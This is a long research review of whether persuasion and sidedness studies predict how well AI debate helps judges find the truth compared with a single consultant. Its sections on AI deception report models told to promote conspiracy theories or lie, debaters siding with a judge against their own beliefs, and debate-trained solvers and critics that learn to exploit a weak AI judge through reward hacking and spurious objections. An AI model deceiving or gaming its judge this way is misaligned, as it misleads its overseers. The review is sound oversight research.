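In sidedness research, an opposed audience is one that disagrees with the message. A debate contains two messages, so any judge with an opinion agrees with one debater and disagrees with the other. Judges who start out wrong are the nearest equivalent to people who oppose a true message, but unlike the 1945 doubters, they also hear an advocate for the view they already hold.

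Rahman and colleagues' division of judges into mainstream and sceptical fits the idea of an opposed audience less well. Before any session, mainstream judges were correct on 64% of the claims in the debate condition and sceptical judges on 62%, so neither group started out opposed to the truth. One of the claims was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Someone with mainstream views might reject it because they believe in masks. Carro and colleagues' division fits better, because they wrote their questions so that a false general belief would make the false specific answer more attractive, but people's general and specific beliefs matched only 67% of the time.

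The judges also differed between Rahman and colleagues' two conditions. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. More careful and practised judges may be harder to talk out of a correct answer, which would make debate seem more protective than it is. Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one case and found the same pattern, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

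#### A closer match with research on resistance

The pattern looks more like the way two-sided messages made audiences more resistant to later arguments. But those messages protected whatever position they advocated. Debate would improve accuracy only if it protected correct answers more than incorrect ones.

Debate seems to have affected human judges differently depending on whether they started out right. Those who started out wrong were about as willing to change their minds after a debate as after a consultancy, while those who started out right were much less willing after a debate. An AI judge did not show the same selectivity. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold certain beliefs, debate seems to have made it hold on to them whether or not they were true. A debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13% to 8% when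 the belief was false. A consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% with true beliefs and raised it from 11% to 21% with false ones.

### Whether closer scrutiny would favour the truth

Sidedness research could still bear on accuracy indirectly. Suppose hearing both sides makes people examine arguments more closely, and close examination favours strong arguments. If true answers usually have the stronger arguments, then $p_T$ should rise or $p_F$ should fall, and either change would widen the truth gap. This is the best reply to the objection that persuasiveness and accuracy are different things, but the strength of the evidence varies greatly from step to step.

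The claim that scrutiny favours strong arguments has the most support, which comes from research on the elaboration likelihood model. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes experiments in which people read either strong or weak arguments under conditions that encouraged more or less thought, such as whether the topic affected them personally. Strong arguments were generally more persuasive, and the difference grew when people thought harder.

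In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of 13 studies with 1,684 people, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, with an average $r$ of .19. If half of all readers are persuaded overall, strong arguments persuade about 60% and weak ones about 40%, a much bigger difference than the 54% against 46% for refutational messages. The prediction interval runs from −.084 to .437, so the next study could still favour the weak arguments.

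In these experiments, an argument could count as strong even if its conclusion was false. Some of the weak arguments used poor evidence or reasoning, but others were about trivial consequences and could still be true. Researchers have also often selected strong arguments by testing in advance which ones readers find convincing, so it is less informative when readers then find them convincing. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* acknowledges that argument quality is complicated to define.

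There is much less evidence that hearing both sides makes people scrutinise arguments more. Researchers usually measure scrutiny by asking people to list the thoughts they had while reading. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues report doing this, so their results offer only hints. In Carro and colleagues' study, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy but only from 58% to 68% after debate. More careful thought could explain the smaller rise, but so could merely seeing the debaters disagree.

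Rahman and colleagues used two AI models to identify the persuasion strategies in their transcripts. Both models found conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates and in 43% to 56% of the consultancies, depending on the judge's beliefs and whether the consultant was right. So debates more often gave judges conflicting evidence to examine, but this does not show that the judges examined it.

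A comparison within the consultancies is more suggestive. When the consultant opposed the judge's first answer, it persuaded the judge 75% of the time if it was right and 51% if it was wrong, a truth gap of 24 points. When it agreed with the judge's first answer, the judge finished on that answer 90% of the time if it was right and 81% if it was wrong, a gap of 9 points. Perhaps people look harder at arguments against their own view, in which case debate would help by ensuring that every judge hears some. But judges who already agreed with the consultant had less room to move toward its answer. The claims that judges first got wrong may also have differed from the claims they first got right.

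Whether the truth has better arguments depends on the question and on what source material the advocates can use. The truth apparently had better arguments in the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, since models were more persuasive when defending correct answers. Those debaters could quote a text that contained the answer. Rahman and colleagues report that factual sources were plentiful for the claims they studied, while misleading sources often took targeted searches to find. This probably gave the true side better material.

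Carro and colleagues found a case where truth had no such advantage. They had groups of three AI judges, all copies of the same model, discuss a debate after reading it. Outnumbered judges who had been assigned a true belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges who had been assigned a false belief adopted the correct answer 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in groups made up of different models. These results suggest that the better-supported answer does not always win an argument, though they come from discussion among judges rather than from debate itself.

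If the whole chain did hold, message research would probably understate debate's advantage, because some of the benefit would show up as lower persuasiveness. Suppose that under closer scrutiny, Rahman and colleagues' correct consultants still convinced judges 84% of the time, but the incorrect ones did so 53% of the time instead of 63%. Judges' accuracy would rise by about 5 percentage points. But average persuasiveness would fall from about 73% to 68%, so a persuasion researcher would conclude that the new procedure worked less well.

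## Honest human arguments and AI arguments that may deceive

The resident presumably believes what her leaflet says about the car park. A consultant assigned the wrong answer has to argue for something false, and may invent evidence. If lies persuade people differently from sincere arguments, findings about leaflets could apply poorly to consultants. How well they apply depends on how honest the messages in sidedness experiments were, and on whether lying harms consultancy or debate more.

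### How honest the messages were

Many sidedness experiments tested messages that promoted a policy or a product. A question such as whether Nazis should be allowed to speak at a high school has no correct answer, so a writer can argue either side without saying anything false. Other experiments concerned facts, but the message could still be true. In the flu vaccine experiment by Xu, Yu and colleagues, the tested messages accurately corrected a false claim.

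The 1945 radio programmes were only partly honest. According to the account reprinted by Schramm, most military experts thought the evidence pointed to a long war. But an Army directive had already set the conclusion, and the researchers knew beforehand that having to leave out Russian help was a weakness. A programme made this way can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

The soldiers most likely to notice that the message left out Russian help were those already counting on it. A judge who has never read the story doesn't have the background to notice a similar omission.

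Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment, also in Schramm, dealt with distrust more directly by putting different bylines on the same articles. The article on atomic submarines was credited either to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all four topics, the net share of cases in which students moved toward the article's position was 23% with a trusted source and 7% with a distrusted one. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, with net shares of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones.

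But the articles were identical and the researchers made up the bylines, so the experiment varied how suspicious readers were, not whether the articles deceived them. Such suspicion makes a consultant less persuasive whether it is defending the true answer or the false one. It widens the truth gap only if judges are more suspicious of the consultants who are lying.

It would therefore be too generous to call all these messages honest. It is safer to say that, from the Army's programmes to Xu and Petty's messages about entrenched attitudes, researchers varied whether a message dealt with the other side but not whether it was truthful, so their average results cannot show the effect of deception.

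### How an AI system comes to defend a false answer

In a debate with assigned answers, one side always has to defend a falsehood. But an AI system can end up arguing for a false answer for several reasons, and experiments have tested some much more than others:

- **It follows an instruction.** The experimenter tells the model which answer to defend. This is the usual design, and Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues and many others used it.
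- **It chooses the answer.** The model may be mistaken, or it may know the right answer and have some reason to mislead the judge. Open consultancy tests the first possibility. None of these experiments tests a model that has developed such a reason of its own.
- **It has trained to win.** Rewards for convincing a judge have shaped how the model argues, whichever answer it is defending. Only a few experiments have done this.

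A debater can be wrong without lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that a lie requires the speaker to believe the claim is false. A debater that sincerely believes its wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that difference would then help the judge less.

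### Models told to promote a falsehood

The clearest recent evidence on AI instructed to argue for falsehoods comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Participants in the United States named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing for one nearly always meant promoting a falsehood. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, starting at about 55 in the first study.

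| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, free to lie | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model was free to lie, it was about as good at moving people away from the truth as toward it. In the accuracy formula, a lone advisor of this kind would have almost no truth gap. Telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Each row is a separate study with its own participants, so comparisons between rows are weaker than comparisons within a row.

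People still moved slightly toward the theories when the model made few false claims. The remaining false claims may have caused some of that shift, but a model can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention, as the Army's programmes did by leaving out Russia.

The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. However, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8). Costello and colleagues suggest that the debunking model seemed more adversarial because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, which may also have affected these ratings.

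*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested shorter messages. In the study, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI verdict and could revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong, and some participants also saw a reason written by GPT-3. When the AI called a false headline true, giving a reason raised belief by 0.32 points more than the verdict alone. For false headlines, reasons that did not logically support the verdict were less persuasive.

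Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This result is less convincing because they had not planned the comparison in advance, and because it measures the size of each change without accounting for how far the person could have moved. Someone who already leans toward the right answer has more room to move when a deceptive AI disagrees than when an honest one agrees. One published trivia example also has its labels reversed. "The black box in a plane is black" is labeled true, and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, is labeled deceptive. This mistake does not affect the comparison, which used headlines.

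### Whether lying makes an argument more persuasive

If false claims were persuasive in themselves, training an advisor to persuade would encourage it to make more of them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*: methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Nearly 77,000 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models that was trying to change their minds about a political issue. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, but with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o it reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

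The false claims may have been a side effect of making more claims overall. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, accurate or not, and the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

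This probably differs from the conspiracy experiments, where removing false claims made promoting conspiracy theories much less effective, because the subjects are different. A policy question usually has plenty of true facts on each side, so an advocate does not need to invent any, whereas far fewer true facts support a false claim about the world. If that is right, deception matters more for the factual questions in debate experiments than for the policy questions in much of sidedness research.

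Hackenburg and colleagues could check whether each claim was accurate, but not whether people ended up closer to the truth, because the issues they studied had no correct answers. Most message experiments have the same limitation.

### Advisors that choose their own answers

If debate had an advantage only because experimenters force consultants to lie, we could infer little from it about real advisors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, avoids this problem because the proposer defends its own solution in both procedures. When asked to solve such problems directly, the five proposers succeeded 61% to 74% of the time, so most of the solutions they defended were probably correct, and the wrong ones were mistakes rather than lies.

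Even so, adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's F1 score by 21 to 25 points for identifying wrong solutions and by 4 to 7 points for identifying correct ones. When a proposer defended a solution without a critic, judges were more inclined to approve it, whether or not it was correct.

So debate can beat a single advisor even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. This also weakens one objection to using message research, because a sincere but mistaken proposer is fairly similar to the sincere author of a leaflet. In a later account that adds mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that debate did better than a single advisor when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

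These results may not extend to deliberate deception, because a proposer that knew about its error, unlike one that was simply mistaken, could try to hide it from the critic.

The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a model will choose to argue against what it believes. They asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, repeatedly and in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model's answers stayed stable across wordings. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs. After reading a description of a judge who leaned the other way, each model chose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own, whether or not they expected an opponent.

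The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no instructions to hold those views. It found the models more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, it rated the arguments against the belief higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

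These questions had no right answers, so a model arguing against its belief was insincere but not necessarily wrong. The judge was also a language model and may have leaned toward the same answers as the debaters before reading anything, which would often have given a debater defending its own belief the easier side. Even if sincerity does help, it helped in both debate and consultancy, so it does not obviously favour debate.

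### Models trained to win

Reinforcement learning lets an AI system do something close to rewriting an argument thousands of times for the same judge and keeping whatever works. People who write leaflets cannot do this, so an AI system could find weaknesses in a judge that no message experiment would reveal.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. In the version without debate, the model wrote a solution and a weaker AI judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward, $r$, was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was $1 - r$. If six of the eight votes accepted a solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge was not trained.

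Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy began to fall, because it had learned to influence the judge without solving the problem. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

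$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

The gain at the peak is small. The more important result is that accuracy held up afterward, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as high, which may have delayed some of the exploitation, although it is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

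However, training did not make the critic honest. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because objecting earned it more reward. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's responses grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

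They also describe a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse. The contrast shows that the solver's answers can improve without the judge's verdicts improving. The debate advantage concerns verdicts, so training could improve the solver and still reduce that advantage.

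Arnesen and colleagues measured judges' verdicts, which became more accurate as debaters trained but not as consultants did. They note that an earlier attempt to train debaters produced no significant improvement. They expect better debaters to help judges as long as the debaters' skill at refutation keeps pace with their general skill at argument.

Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is encouraging, but a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. They did not test models that had learned to deceive during earlier training, which they left for future work.

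### Whether the author is an AI or a liar

Message research mostly studies sincere human authors, while consultancy experiments mostly study AI authors that are insincere half the time. If their results differ, the cause could be either the use of AI authors or the insincerity. Separating the two would take an experiment in which both human and AI authors argue for true and false answers to the same questions.

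Michael and colleagues came closest to testing this difference, because they used both human and GPT-4 consultants. Human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time and GPT-4 did so far less often, so deception was less of a problem on that task when the consultant was an AI. But GPT-4 was also less persuasive when it argued for true answers, and much stronger models now exist.

The other experiments each change only one thing. Xu, Yu and colleagues put different labels on the same corrections, which tests what people think of an AI source rather than what an AI would write. Danry and colleagues compared honest and deceptive explanations, but an AI wrote both. They say it is unclear whether the results would apply to deceptive explanations written by people.

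The effect of conversation is also easy to mistake for an effect of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with a model were more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The effect of an AI-written leaflet may therefore predict the effect of an AI consultant less well than one would expect given that an AI produces both.

### Whether a judge can tell a false rebuttal from a true one

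Deception might increase debate's advantage because a lying consultant has no opponent to expose it. But a lying debater can attack a true answer with invented objections. The effect on the forecast depends on whether deception reduces accuracy more in debate or in consultancy.

Consultancy has some built-in protection, because the consultant is defending a falsehood in only half the sessions. Suppose that freedom to lie raises $p_F$, the success rate of consultants with the false answer, by $\Delta$, and leaves honest consultants unaffected. Consultancy accuracy then falls by $\Delta/2$. In a debate, someone is defending the false answer every time. If freedom to lie raises the share of debates that the false side wins by $\delta$, debate accuracy falls by the whole of $\delta$. Deception therefore increases debate's advantage only if

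$$\delta < \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

For example, suppose lying helps consultants on the wrong side persuade 10 more judges in every hundred, so that accuracy under consultancy falls 5 points. If opponents in debate expose most of the lies and the false side wins only 2 more debates in every hundred, debate's advantage grows by 3 points. If the false side wins 8 more, the advantage shrinks by 3. Debate's advantage therefore grows only if opponents cancel more than half of what lying gains a consultant.

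There is some evidence that a true rebuttal can undo the effect of a false argument. After a model with its safeguards removed had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues had another instance of the model rebut its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. But the researchers also told participants that the first model had misled them, and a debate judge would not be told which side was misleading. The researchers also did not test whether a false rebuttal could undo the effect of a truthful conversation just as well.

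False rebuttals can persuade people when no one is there to defend the truth, which an opponent in a debate could at least try to do. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people believed a true headline less when an AI wrongly called it false, and less still when the AI made up a reason.

Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic can help. They weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly invented errors, and the judge readily accepted them. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and the solver was nearly as accurate as in debate with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, a reply brought no benefit, much as rebuttals added little in the earlier experiments. Replies may be most useful when the critic invents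 errors that the judge cannot check.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics. A critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

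None of these studies measured $\Delta$ and $\delta$ together. A fairly direct way to do so would be to run debates and consultancies with and without the instruction to use only accurate arguments. Until then, the best guess depends on the judge. An opponent who exposes lies probably helps people who can ask for evidence or compare quotations they know to be genuine, so message research built on truthful texts is more likely to understate debate's advantage for them. The same research could just as easily overstate debate's advantage for a weak AI judge that believes invented objections.

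## Human experiments with opposing speakers and a known answer

In sidedness experiments, a single author writes the message, and there is usually no right answer to check the audience's judgment against. Some other experiments with people are more like a debate. They resemble one most closely when two real opponents speak, the researchers score the audience on accuracy, and the speakers are free to mislead. A few studies have all three features.

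Nearly all of them lack a consultant, though. They compare two speakers with no speaker, with one honest source, or with one speaker who is always wrong. Write $D$ for a judge's accuracy after a debate, $C$ for accuracy after a consultancy and $A$ for accuracy alone. The debate advantage is then

$$D - C = (D - A) - (C - A),$$

and an experiment that compares two speakers with none measures only $D - A$.

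The missing part, $C - A$, varies a lot. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges working alone could do little better than guess, and human consultants raised their accuracy to 74%, so $C - A$ was about 24 points. In the study by Carro and colleagues, it was slightly negative. Comparing two speakers with none can therefore greatly overstate debate's advantage over a consultant when the judge starts out knowing little, and understate it when a consultant makes the judge less accurate.

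### Paid writers and hurried readers

The two early experiments that found no benefit from debate have all three features. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers read long stories and argued for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could run to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Each time a judge picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, so misleading a judge paid five times as much.

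The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to search the story. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also had both writers' quotations, and on others they had the quotations and the arguments. The researchers had picked wrong answers that tempted earlier readers, and they report accuracy separately for each kind:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
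|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 points, and adding the advocates' own arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Competition did help here, because the quotations chosen by the two opposing advocates directed readers to the right parts of the story. Sidedness research is mostly about the arguments, so it would have missed the benefit of the quotations.

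Every ten extra words in an argument also made judges about 1.2 points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. Among 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or come to ignore them later. These 21 were no more accurate than the workers who used the arguments.

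The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so this was closer to double consultancy than to debate. The researchers suspected that judges needed to see the arguments answered, and tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). New writers attacked the existing arguments. The 16 judges had all done well in a pilot. They had five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

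Judges who saw only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Judges who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after them. At the end, they were also wrong slightly more often than judges who saw only the quotations (20.7% compared with 17.5%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers made abstaining more worthwhile, the error rates were almost identical, at 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without.

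One possible explanation is that these judges could look at the story, so they had less to gain than judges who could not see it at all. They also couldn't question the writers, and the exchange stopped after one reply. Poor arguments seem a less likely explanation, because two people rated a sample of them and the average was above 7 out of 10.

These results suggest that debate adds little for a supervisor who can already check much of the evidence. They do not predict whether debate would beat a single advisor, because nobody read an argument for only one answer.

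### Experts with money riding on the answer

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, the political scientists Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) ran an experiment close to a debate to find out whether competing expert witnesses help juries. They gave 324 adults mathematics problems from a US college entrance test, each with two possible answers. Participants had 60 seconds per problem, and won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

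Before each problem, two other participants saw the correct answer and acted as experts. One earned 50 cents for every person who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every person who got it wrong. The other had the opposite incentive. Everyone knew about these incentives, but only the experts knew who had which, and both could lie.

Economists call statements that a speaker can make without penalty "cheap talk". In the standard model, a listener should ignore cheap talk from a speaker who is as likely to want the listener wrong as right, a description that fits a consultant quite well. The exception is a speaker who gives a reason clear enough for the listener to check, and both consultancy and debate depend on speakers giving such reasons.

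In the simplest version of the experiment, the experts gave no reasons and only announced an answer. The researchers then added penalties for lying, or a check in which the experimenter silently replaced any false statement with the true answer. In another version, the experts exchanged reasons. These are the estimated changes in percentage points:

| Version | Experts telling the truth, compared with the simplest version | Participants answering correctly, compared with working alone |
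|---|---|---|
| Answers only | – | +14 |
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 | +51 |
| 50% chance of a check | +5 | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check and a $1 penalty if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Exchange of reasons | −11 | +44 |

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that competition helps even when experts face no penalties and give no reasons. That seems to overstate the evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gain runs from just below zero to 28. The gain also came from occasions when both experts named the true answer. Participants seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right, which worked because both lied on only two occasions. Debaters with assigned answers always disagree, so their judge can't use agreement as a clue.

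The $1 penalty is more encouraging because it was small compared with the up to $5.50 that a hostile expert could typically gain by misleading everyone. But someone has to know that a statement is false to penalize it. Debate is meant for questions where the supervisor does not know the answer, so penalties could cover only claims that can be checked separately. The highlighted quotations in the experiment by Michael and colleagues provide such a check.

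The condition in which the experts exchanged reasons most closely resembles debate. Each expert had three chances to give a reason and respond to the other, and participants read the transcript before answering. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, as in a debate with assigned answers. Participants still did much better than people working alone, and generally better than those who saw the experts' answers without reasons.

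The 44-point estimate probably overstates the average gain. It is a statistical model's estimate for a typical participant and problem. Average earnings rose by only about 13 cents a problem. A right answer earned a dollar more than a wrong one and 50 cents more than a blank, so this rise is equivalent to changing 13 in every 100 answers from wrong to right, or 26 from blank to right.

The benefit also depended on the problem. In a second analysis of these experiments, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, counted a problem as hard if fewer than half of the people working alone had solved it. Estimated earnings per problem were:

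| Condition | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Experts' answers only | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Experts' answers and reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| Experts' answers, all checked | 45 cents | 38 cents |

On hard problems, people did better with the experts than alone, but hearing the experts' reasons helped no more than hearing only their answers. Boudreau and McCubbins think that most participants could not follow the reasons, or that the experts had stopped giving any and were accusing each other of lying. The small AI debaters trained by Arnesen and colleagues showed a similar pattern. This is bad news for debate, because supervisors most need help with questions they can't answer themselves.

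Reasons did help participants who were weaker at mathematics. Those with below-median test scores earned 27 cents a problem with reasons, compared with 9 cents alone, and the gap between them and stronger participants was no longer statistically significant. But some of these weaker participants had outscored 87% of test-takers nationally, so their results are a poor guide to how a judge would do on questions far beyond their ability.

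These experiments have everything needed to compare debate with a single advisor except a condition in which a lone expert has a 50% chance of being hostile. That condition, called consultancy, would have been easy to add.

### Opposing experts in mock trials

In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court suggested that opposing experts protect juries from unreliable science. The psychologist Margaret Kovera has tested this with mock jurors. According to Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, experts do point out the flaws in a colleague's research when asked to testify against it. The safeguard seems to fail when jurors have to use that testimony.

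In a 2008 experiment by Levett and Kovera, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert gave either valid or invalid testimony. Some jurors read no opposing testimony. Others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either gave standard testimony or addressed the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read an opposing expert's testimony convicted more often, regardless of whether the defence expert's testimony was valid or the prosecution expert addressed its methods. They became more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at recognising invalid testimony.

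If debate judges reacted in this way, an opponent would make the first speaker less persuasive without widening the truth gap.

This result is the least favourable to debate among these studies. Its baseline is also the most relevant, because a lone expert who may be unreliable is much like a consultant. However, the experiment lacks two of the three features. The researchers knew whether the testimony was valid but not whether the defendant was guilty, so a verdict could not be right or wrong. The experts were also characters in a transcript, and presenting a flawed study is different from trying to deceive.

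General scepticism may matter less in a debate too. A juror who distrusts both experts can decide the case on the other evidence, but a debate judge has to choose one of the two answers, and distrusting both debaters equally gives the judge no reason to prefer either.

Another mock trial, with 155 participants, had a more hopeful result. The prosecution's case included invalid testimony about hair comparison. Jurors gave more not-guilty verdicts when a defence expert explained the testimony's limitations, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But every juror was given invalid testimony, so jurors who distrusted all experts would have voted the same way.

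The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that, overall, opposing testimony only sometimes helps jurors see flaws. Training might help. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* cites evidence that people can learn to make more sophisticated judgments about scientific quality. A developer could train its debate judges, whereas most jurors serve only once.

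### Replying to science deniers

In six online experiments with 1,773 people, two German psychologists tested what happens when a scientist does or does not appear in public with someone who rejects well-established findings. Participants heard or read a denier's arguments, usually against vaccination for an invented disease and in one experiment against action on climate change. An advocate for science then either replied or did not appear.

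The advocate's reply reduced the damage done by the denier, whether it gave the facts or exposed the denier's rhetorical trick, such as demanding that a vaccine be 100% safe. Doing both worked no better than doing one. But in most of the experiments, people were still less favourable to the scientific position after the discussion than before it.

A comparison with consultancy would need a group that these experiments did not include, in which an advocate speaks unopposed. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the lone denier represents only that half. If support fell by 15 points after a lone denier and rose by 5 after a lone advocate, the average would be a fall of 5. A discussion that lowered support by 3 points would beat that average, and one that lowered it by 7 would not. The experiments' findings are compatible with both outcomes.

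The same two psychologists and a colleague later tried to make such discussions less harmful. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people a mock television discussion about the invented disease. Having five advocates face one denier worked no better than having three face three, even when every guest spoke. Warning viewers beforehand that equal treatment of unequal positions can mislead reduced the harm, with or without a reply from an advocate.

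This warning would be hard to use in a debate. Viewers of a programme about vaccination can easily guess which side has less evidence, but a debate judge already knows that one of the two answers is wrong, and a general warning would not help the judge identify which one.

Like sidedness research, these experiments measure attitudes and intentions instead of accuracy. The denier does mislead people, but both the denier and the advocate follow fixed scripts. For debate, the experiments mainly suggest that an honest opponent undoes only part of the harm from a misleading speaker.

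### Equal room for unequal evidence

Journalists create false balance when they give two positions equal room although the evidence or expert opinion heavily favours one. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether full information prevents this distortion. All participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. When rating how far the experts agreed, those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between the issues, even though they could see the answer in the count.

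Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that people who read the comments were about a third less likely to think there was a consensus. The topics were economic issues and films, according to the University of Waterloo, where Koehler works. Northwestern University (2022) reports research finding that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change.

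Debate gives each answer the same space however strong the evidence is, so it may carry a similar risk, though more to the judge's confidence than to the verdict. Suppose the evidence justifies 90% confidence in the right answer, but two equally long cases leave the judge only 65% confident. The judge still picks the right answer, but the score under the rule that Michael and colleagues used falls from about −0.15 to −0.62, before any deduction for length.

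Koehler's experiments have a known answer, since the researcher knew how the panel had divided. But each expert only left a comment, so there was no exchange between opponents, and the experts were not trying to mislead anyone. The baseline, a complete and honest count of expert opinion, is also much harder to beat than a consultant, and a supervisor of an unreliable AI system does not have such a count. The result is a reason to prefer the count when one exists, but not to prefer a single advisor to a debate.

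### Better or worse news than sidedness research

The studies differ in which features they have and in what they compare two speakers with:

| Study | Two real opponents | Accuracy as the outcome | Speakers free to mislead | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Quotations without arguments |
| Boudreau and McCubbins | Yes | Yes | Yes | No experts |
| Levett and Kovera | Scripted | No, verdicts | No | One expert, valid or not |
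| Schmid and colleagues | Scripted | No, attitudes and intentions | Scripted | Advocates who stay silent |
| Koehler | Comments only | Yes, about expert agreement | No | A full count of experts |

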